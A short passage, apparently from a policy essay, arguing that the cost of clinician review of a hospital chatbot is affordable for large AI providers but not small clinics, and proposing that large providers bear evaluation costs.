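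Cost matters most for small organisations. The two-year review of the hospital chatbot described earlier would take clinicians 3,200 hours, or $480,000 at an assumed rate of $150 an hour. A small clinic could not afford that, and requiring it to pay would probably lead it to drop the chatbot or fake the review. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold in New York's RAISE Act, the same review would cost about 0.05% of revenue a year. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Large providers could therefore be required to pay, while clinics and charities supply only the outcomes they already record.
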